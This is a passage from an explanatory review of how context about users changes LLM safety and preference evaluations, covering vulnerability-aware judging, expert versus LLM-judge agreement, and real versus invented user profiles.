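Real users often say something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they put up to five profile facts in the question and had the models write new answers.

The researchers chose the facts using two rankings of the 14 factors. Ten professionals per theme ranked the factors by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 factors for health themes and 3.75 for finance. What people say they would disclose may differ from what they type when they have a problem.

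When the question included five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. A gap of about one point remained between the judge's scores with and without the full profile. With the professionals' ranking, this gap was 0.7 to 0.9 points for finance and 1.3 to 1.4 for health.

These gaps apparently ignore whether the profile raised or lowered the score. For Claude's health advice to low-vulnerability users, for example, the reported gap is 0.90, even though the two average scores differ by only 0.14. Random variation in the judge's scores therefore keeps the gap above zero even when the profile makes no difference on average. In finance, the remaining gap for highly vulnerable users was about the same size as the gap for low-vulnerability users, although the profile tended to raise the score for the low-vulnerability group. In health, the remaining gap for highly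 vulnerable users was nearly twice as large as the gap for low-vulnerability users, which is better evidence that five facts were not enough.

### Whether experts would agree with the judge

Because no experts checked o3's scores, they could be too high or too low. Other studies of health advice have found both errors:

- In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a dietitian and two nutritionists rescored 50 answers about clinical nutrition. Two LLM judges rated the answers as substantially safer than the experts did, but the experts also disagreed with one another about safety.
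- In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges all accepted more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, on a sample of 50.
- In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges was stricter than licensed clinicians, scoring clinical safety 0.95 points lower on average.

A judge that is always one point too strict would still measure the effect of a profile correctly, because the error appears in both scores. But a judge would exaggerate the effect if it overreacted to the profile, for instance by lowering the score whenever the profile mentioned debt, and understate it if it missed real dangers. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2025 study by In and colleagues in which common safety judges often missed real dangers when they had a user's profile. To find out whether o3 makes either mistake, experts would need to rate the same answers with and without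 the profiles.

People and LLM judges can agree closely when they compare answers for a given user profile, which is an easier task. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), graduate students read a profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two answers. An LLM judge agreed with their majority choice 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, but the task didn't require deciding how dangerous either answer was.

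Each average for highly vulnerable users in the table is based on only 12 hypothetical Americans. The same profiles appear with several questions, so the paper's narrow confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty about other users. The professionals also began each profile by describing the risks that unsafe advice would pose to that client. This helps find hidden dangers, but it selects people for whom generic advice is likely to fail, so the two-point drop may not apply to a typical person with a low income or a chronic illness.

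### Whether to mark a model down for facts it never had

In the first experiment, the judge received the information that the 17-year-old had anorexia, but the model did not. A low score can be an accurate estimate of the danger to her, even though it may seem unfair to the model. Whether it is the right score depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

To estimate harm across everyone who might ask, an evaluator can average over users, as in the coffee example. Suppose 60% of people asking for health advice have low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high. The scores in the table then average about 4.7, close to the 5.0 that the judge gave without a profile. But the score without a profile doesn't show that the advice scores below 3 for the 10% with high vulnerability.

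An evaluator should judge the model's choice by comparing its answer with others the model could have written from the same question. The weight-loss answer could have mentioned eating disorders at the start, which would have protected the teenager without making the answer much worse for anyone else. An evaluator can reasonably mark it down for giving the warning late, but not for omitting a recovery plan for anorexia.

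The model could also have asked the user for context. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* tested six models on 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains and found that information about the user raised safety scores by 43.2%. An agent that chose which facts to ask for improved scores by up to 31.6%, using an average of 2.7 questions. This is fairly strong evidence that models can get much of the benefit without a full profile, although real users may refuse to answer or leave first.

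### Real conversations and facts from earlier chats

The objection about unknown facts is weaker when the user has already disclosed those facts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied chat histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated for research. They adapted Kempermann and colleagues' scale and used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge.

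For each health conversation, a model built a profile from lasting facts the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The judge scored ChatGPT's replies with and without this profile. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its least safe reply and counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk. They could make the comparison for 5,657 conversations from 427 users.

| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
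|---|---:|---:|---:|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Average scores fell by 0.58 to 0.73 points. About one in four conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. The high-risk share rose most in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 percentage points. A training plan may be harmless for most adults but risky for someone who mentioned recent surgery in another chat.

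The judge's prompt kept the rule that allowed a one-point deduction for vulnerable users, which could explain the average drop of less than one point. But 12.5% to 14.9% of conversations lost three points or more, which the rule alone can't explain. Random variation can't fully explain the drop either, because scores fell about three times as often as they rose. The profiles probably revealed additional risks, though those risks could have lowered scores by much less on average than the reported drop.

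This study also lacks a check by clinicians. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but the judge had rated those conversations without seeing the profile. The sample consists of paid crowdworkers, and the conversations with usable profiles were riskier than average even before the judge saw the profiles.

Using real histories addresses the complaint that the researchers invented the users, but only partly addresses the complaint about fairness. The profiles contain everything relevant that the extraction model found in a user's earlier conversations, whether or not ChatGPT could retrieve it when it replied. If ChatGPT could retrieve it, ignoring a known ulcer or operation is a failure of the model. If it couldn't, the company might fix the problem by giving the model better memory, but would then have to store more of its users' medical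 information.

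## Whether context brings raters closer to the actual user

Raters can agree and still be wrong about what the user wanted. Suppose the user who asked for help with a pumpkin pie has 20 guests and no dietary restrictions. Three raters compare a large recipe with a wheat crust and a small gluten-free one. Without context, two choose the wheat crust and one chooses the gluten-free recipe, so their agreement rate is 67% and two of the three match the user's preference. They then read context made up by a language model, which says that the user needs a small gluten-free pie. All three now choose the gluten-free recipe, so their agreement rate rises to 100%, but none of them matches the user's preference.

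Agreement between raters can't reveal this kind of error. If each rater independently matches the asker's choice between two answers with probability *a*, two raters agree with each other with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

This comes to 82% when *a* is 90%, and also when *a* is 10%.

Malaviya and colleagues measured only agreement among raters. The people who wrote the benchmark queries never saw the study's answers, so nobody knows which ones they would have preferred. To find out whether context brings raters closer to the asker, researchers need a record of what the asker wanted or chose. Web search researchers have been producing such records for longer than language model researchers have.

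### How well outsiders guess what a searcher wanted

In *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues had 11 academics install a browser plugin that logged their Google searches. Within about two days of searching, the academics labelled their own queries, 605 in all, by what they had been looking for. Four of the researchers then labelled the same queries without knowing what the searchers had been looking for, with at least two researchers per query. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa.

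| What the label describes | Outsiders with each other | Outsiders with the searcher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| How much location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Format wanted, such as text, image or map | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| How much the date matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| How much the source's authority matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Purpose: information, a particular site or a transaction | 0.29 | 0.09 |
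| How specific the results should be | 0.26 | 0.05 |

On six of the seven labels, outsiders agreed with each other more than with the searcher. The gap was widest for time. Outsiders agreed moderately well about which queries needed recent results, but their labels were only weakly related to what the searchers had wanted. Outsiders who read the same few words can make the same wrong guess when those words don't show what the searcher wants. Searchers marked 90 queries as highly time-sensitive, and only two of those contained a word about time. None of the 33 queries for which they wanted images, such as "photosynthesis", contained a word like "picture".

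Part of the gap may exist because the outsiders co-wrote the paper that introduced these categories, and so may have shared an understanding of the labels that the searchers lacked. The sample of searchers was also small and unusual. Still, the outsiders did worst at labeling purpose and specificity, which resemble the intent and level of detail that the 2024 study's follow-up questions often covered.

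### People who judge results for their own searches

A much larger experiment collected preferences between sets of search results instead of labels. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors in the United States to contribute queries from their own Google histories, and collected 23,530. Each assessor then compared two sets of ten results for their own query and for five randomly chosen queries from other people. Assessors were told to pick the set they would prefer if they had issued the query, and the screen did not show which query was their own.

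In five experiments, the researchers made one set of results worse by altering Google's ranking, assuming that the original order is better on average. They scored a vote for the better set as +1, a vote for the worse set as −1 and no preference as 0. Owners, the people who had contributed the query, had a higher average score in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

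The table shows how many assessors an evaluator would need to establish that the better set was better.

| How the two sets differed | Owners needed | Non-owners needed | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Results 12–20 against results 42–50, below the same top result | 19 | 24 | 21%* |
| Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 | 41%* |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
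| Result 21 inserted into a list of results 1 and 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| Results for the full query against results with its third word removed | 24 | 43 | 44%* |

Asterisks mark the experiments with a significant difference in scores. The last row is the closest to an underspecified query. For example, one set of results was for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" and the other for the same words without "Mastercard". Owners chose the wrong set less often than non-owners, presumably because they knew whether the missing word mattered.

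Owners had a modest advantage per vote. Average scores differed by 0.003 to 0.049, so owners cast at most about five more net correct votes per 100. This advantage still greatly reduces the number of assessors needed, because that number depends on the square of the average score, and a slight increase in a small score makes a large difference.

Memory could explain some of the owners' advantage. In three of the five experiments, the better set was Google's current top ten, and the owners had probably seen much of it when they first searched. But the experiment in the first row avoided this problem by using lower-ranked results in both sets, and the owners still did significantly better.

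The study measured accuracy against Google's ranking, which is only an average, so an owner who truly preferred the altered results counted as wrong. The study therefore shows that owners' votes were more informative than strangers', but it doesn't report how often strangers chose the same set as the owner.

A sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Ordinary assessors had disliked the change, while measurements from live traffic were closer to neutral. The owners' verdicts were also nearly neutral. This suggests that owners can correct a misleading result from ordinary assessors, but readers can't check this because Google kept the details of the change secret.

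### Whether a description could replace the owner

The non-owners weren't told what the owner wanted, so the experiment can't show how much a description would reduce their disadvantage. Chouldechova and Mease cite a study by Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008) that compared generalists with specialists on programming and biomedical queries. The generalists paid too much attention to whether the query's words were prominent on the page. They rated pages more accurately when specialists described what the searcher was looking for. This supports the idea of giving raters context, but those descriptions came from people who understood the subject, while the 2024 contexts came from models that had only the query.

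Two other studies they review suggest limits to what ownership adds. Voorhees (2000) found that having a search topic's author assess the results made little difference to the relative performance of search systems. Bailey and colleagues (2008) found that topic authors agreed more with experts who hadn't written the topic than with people who were neither authors nor experts. Part of what raters lack may therefore be knowledge of the subject, which facts about the user don't supply.

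Clicks are a cheaper record of what searchers wanted. *User intent and assessor disagreement in web search evaluation* (Kazai, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2013) examines how users' intent relates to disagreement among assessors. According to *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020), assessors who compare documents agree better with users' click preferences than assessors who grade each document separately. This may be because seeing two documents together gives the assessor context. For example, a rater who reads two answers about coffee, one of which mentions blood pressure, learns that some people who ask might have blood pressure problems.

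### Guessing the context behind Arena votes

Pitis and colleagues tested whether a language model could similarly recover useful context. They used 1,000 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena in which the user had preferred one answer. Since Arena users vote on replies to their own prompts, accuracy here means agreement with the person who asked.

GPT-4 read each prompt with its two answers, decided which answer was better, and wrote a short criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. The judges saw the criterion but not GPT-4's choice. In a second version, GPT-4 was shown which answer the user had chosen and wrote the criterion the user had probably applied.

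| Judge | No context | Context guessed from the prompt and answers | Context written after seeing the vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| Mistral reward model | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| The same reward model after training on reversals | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| Average of all nine models tested | 72.2% | 75.5% | 82.3% |

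The guessed context helped every judge, but most of the gains were small. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples of 1,000 items, the margin of error for a change is a little under four points. GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 5.1 points exceeds this, while the trained model's gain of 0.9 is well within it. Pairing the items would make the comparison more precise.

Even GPT-4 Turbo's gain may have little to do with knowing more about the user. As a judge, it scored each answer alone, and the researchers broke ties at random. The paper doesn't report how many ties there were, but suppose the judge gave equal scores on 20% of pairs and was right on 77.5% of the rest, which would produce its 72% accuracy. If a criterion only helped it separate half of the tied pairs, and it was right on 77.5% of those too, its accuracy would rise to almost 75%. GPT-4 also wrote the criterion after comparing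 both answers, so the judge got the benefit of a direct comparison it hadn't made.

The trained model's results suggest that GPT-4's guessed criteria were the main obstacle. Training had made the model much better at following a stated criterion, so it should have gained more than the untrained model if GPT-4's criteria had described what the voters wanted, but it gained slightly less. A judge that followed the guessed criteria perfectly would only reproduce GPT-4's choices, including the mistakes.

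### Why context written after the vote leaks the answer

The last column of the table can't be used to forecast what judges could achieve with the user's true context, because GPT-4 knew the result that the judge had to predict. GPT-4 could describe a feature of the winning answer, and the judge could then find the answer with that feature.

Suppose a coffee drinker votes for the answer about benefits because it has a nicer layout. GPT-4 is given the vote and writes that the answer should explain coffee's antioxidants. The judge uses this criterion to pick the benefits answer, and its choice counts as correct because it matches the vote, even though the user voted for a different reason. The choice would also count as correct if the user had voted by coin toss.

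This effect can be strong. In the test by Jia and colleagues, GPT-4.1 usually chose the answer an Arena voter had rejected when it was given criteria written to favour that answer. The 85.8% and 90.9% in the Arena experiment measure how well judges follow such criteria.

True context could do better or worse than the guesses. It might include a fact no model could infer, such as a medical diagnosis, but it wouldn't explain every vote, because people sometimes vote carelessly or for reasons unrelated to their circumstances. A fair test would record the context before the asker saw either answer.

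### Predicting new choices from old ones

Context can also come from a user's earlier choices, which doesn't leak the answer as long as the test uses different choices. Pitis and colleagues created five artificial users, each with a written profile of tastes, and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then read up to 32 of a user's choices and wrote a new profile from them. The reward model they trained used this inferred profile to predict the user's choices on other prompts.

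| Artificial user | No profile | Profile inferred from 32 choices | Original profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: values ethics and technical depth | 64.9% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2: wants precise, direct information | 78.0% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3: likes creative interpretation | 31.3% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4: likes storytelling and poetic language | 37.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5: wants practical, inclusive answers | 53.0% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
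| **Average** | **52.8%** | **76.2%** | **80.3%** |

Without a profile, the reward model did well for the user who wanted direct information and worse than chance for the two who liked creative writing. An inferred profile raised accuracy for those two by about 40 points. Even two earlier choices raised average accuracy to 63.7%. Context may therefore matter most for people whose tastes differ from a judge's defaults, and an average over all users could hide much of that benefit.

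These gains are probably larger than real users would produce. The researchers chose profiles that differed from one another, and a model made every choice to fit a written description. When Hong and colleagues used real users' choices, adding a profile raised their reward model's accuracy by only five points. A smaller gain is unsurprising because their profiles held broad traits instead of tastes inferred from earlier votes. Still, the result is direct evidence that true information about users can bring a judge's choices closer to theirs.

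An asker's choice is the best evidence of which answer the person liked, but it is a limited standard because people can like an answer that is false or bad for them. For example, a teenager recovering from anorexia might vote for a strict diet plan. Context that led a rater to reject that plan would improve the evaluation even though it lowered agreement with the asker.

### The case for judging without a stated intent

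Some evaluators deliberately don't tell raters what the searcher wanted. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection for testing search systems, built from 14,469 documents of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors judged how relevant documents were to 46 queries, using their own interpretation of each query. The researchers argue that this is closer to real search, because users type short queries and the system has to rank documents without a description of the user's intent.

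The argument suits this collection because the queries came from the most frequent searches on the court's website. Many people had typed similar words, probably for different reasons, so no single statement of intent would be true of all of them. A system that ranked documents well for one invented user could serve most of the others badly. If the raters' interpretations vary in the same proportions as the users' do, their combined judgments reflect the whole group.

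But four auditors who helped curate the documents may not interpret queries as the court's other users do. The researchers also rewrote some queries as fuller phrases, which makes the test a little less like real searches.

They acknowledge that raters may interpret a query differently, and that this can penalise documents that suit another reading. One query was "regimento interno", or rules of procedure. Both the court and its training institute have such rules. One rater might accept documents about both, while another might reject everything about the institute.

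All raters gave the same grade to 54% of the query-document pairs, but most of those pairs were plainly irrelevant. Among the 452 pairs in which at least one rater saw some relevance, raters were unanimous on only 77 (17%). On 150 (33%), one rater called the document relevant and another called it irrelevant.

The final grades hide much of this. The researchers scored documents as 0 for irrelevant, 1 for partially relevant or 2 for relevant, then averaged and rounded. If two raters give a 2 and two give a 0, the document becomes partially relevant, a grade that nobody chose. If one gives a 2 and three give a 0, their rule rounds the average of 0.5 down to 0, so a document that fully meets the needs of a quarter of users would count as irrelevant.

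This also affects the test of LLM judges in the same paper. The LLMs' grades sometimes produced a ranking of search systems closer to the one from the averaged human grades than a single person's grades did. This shows a model can reproduce the auditors' combined interpretation, which may not be what searchers meant.

Raters can have information about the user that the system lacks. Evaluators could give the system only the query, write out several likely intents, have raters judge the same documents for each intent, and average the results according to how common each intent is. This would also show which users the system served badly. The 2024 study came close to this in the setting where only the raters saw the context, but it used one invented user per query.

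### Invented users and real ones

People who checked the 2024 study's contexts judged whether the questions and possible answers were important and realistic, not whether the chosen answers were true of the person who wrote the query. A plausible context can easily be false. If each of nine invented facts independently has an 80% chance of being true of that person, there is only a 13% chance that all nine are true.

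That may not matter if only a few facts affect the verdict. Let *q* be the chance that the invented context is right about those facts. Raters match the asker's choice with probability *a* when it is right, *w* when it is wrong, and *n* when they have no context. Invented context then brings them closer to the asker on average if

q × a + (1 − q) × w > n, or q > (n − w) / (a − w).

With *a* at 90%, *w* at 40% and *n* at 70%, context helps only if it is right more than 60% of the time. If the verdict depends on two facts, each with an 80% chance of being true, *q* is 64% and the context helps slightly. If it depends on three such facts, *q* falls to 51%, and raters would do better without the context.

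An error about one person would matter less if the invented users resembled real ones as a group. Suppose one model's pie recipe beats another's 90% of the time for people who avoid gluten and 40% of the time for everyone else. If 5% of real users avoid gluten, the model's overall win rate is 42.5%. If half of the invented users avoid gluten, its win rate is 65%, and the ranking of the two models reverses. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o choose answers that were consistent with one another, but they didn't match how often each answer appeared to its frequency among real users. They also note that their list of context types is incomplete.

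Invented context is clearly useful when the models see it too, because the invented user is then part of the test. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence of how models handle stated needs than of which default answers real users would prefer.

Askers can supply the true context for their queries, but relying on them can bias the sample of queries. Verberne and colleagues let participants withhold any query, and Chouldechova and Mease discouraged assessors from sharing highly personal ones. The remaining queries may leave out the situations in which context matters most, such as illness or debt. The queries from Chouldechova and Mease's assessors also contained about half as many spelling errors as a random sample of Google searches, possibly because people chose the corrected version from their history. Some assessors never returned to judge their own queries, and the researchers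 could use only 39% to 55% of the queries in each experiment.

Evaluators could combine the two approaches. They could ask a small sample of real users about their circumstances, then use the answers to set how often each kind of invented user appears. For the pie query, they could ask people who had recently looked for a recipe whether they avoid gluten and how many guests they expect. The survey would still miss people who decline to answer, but it would replace GPT-4o's unstated assumptions with frequencies that other researchers could check.
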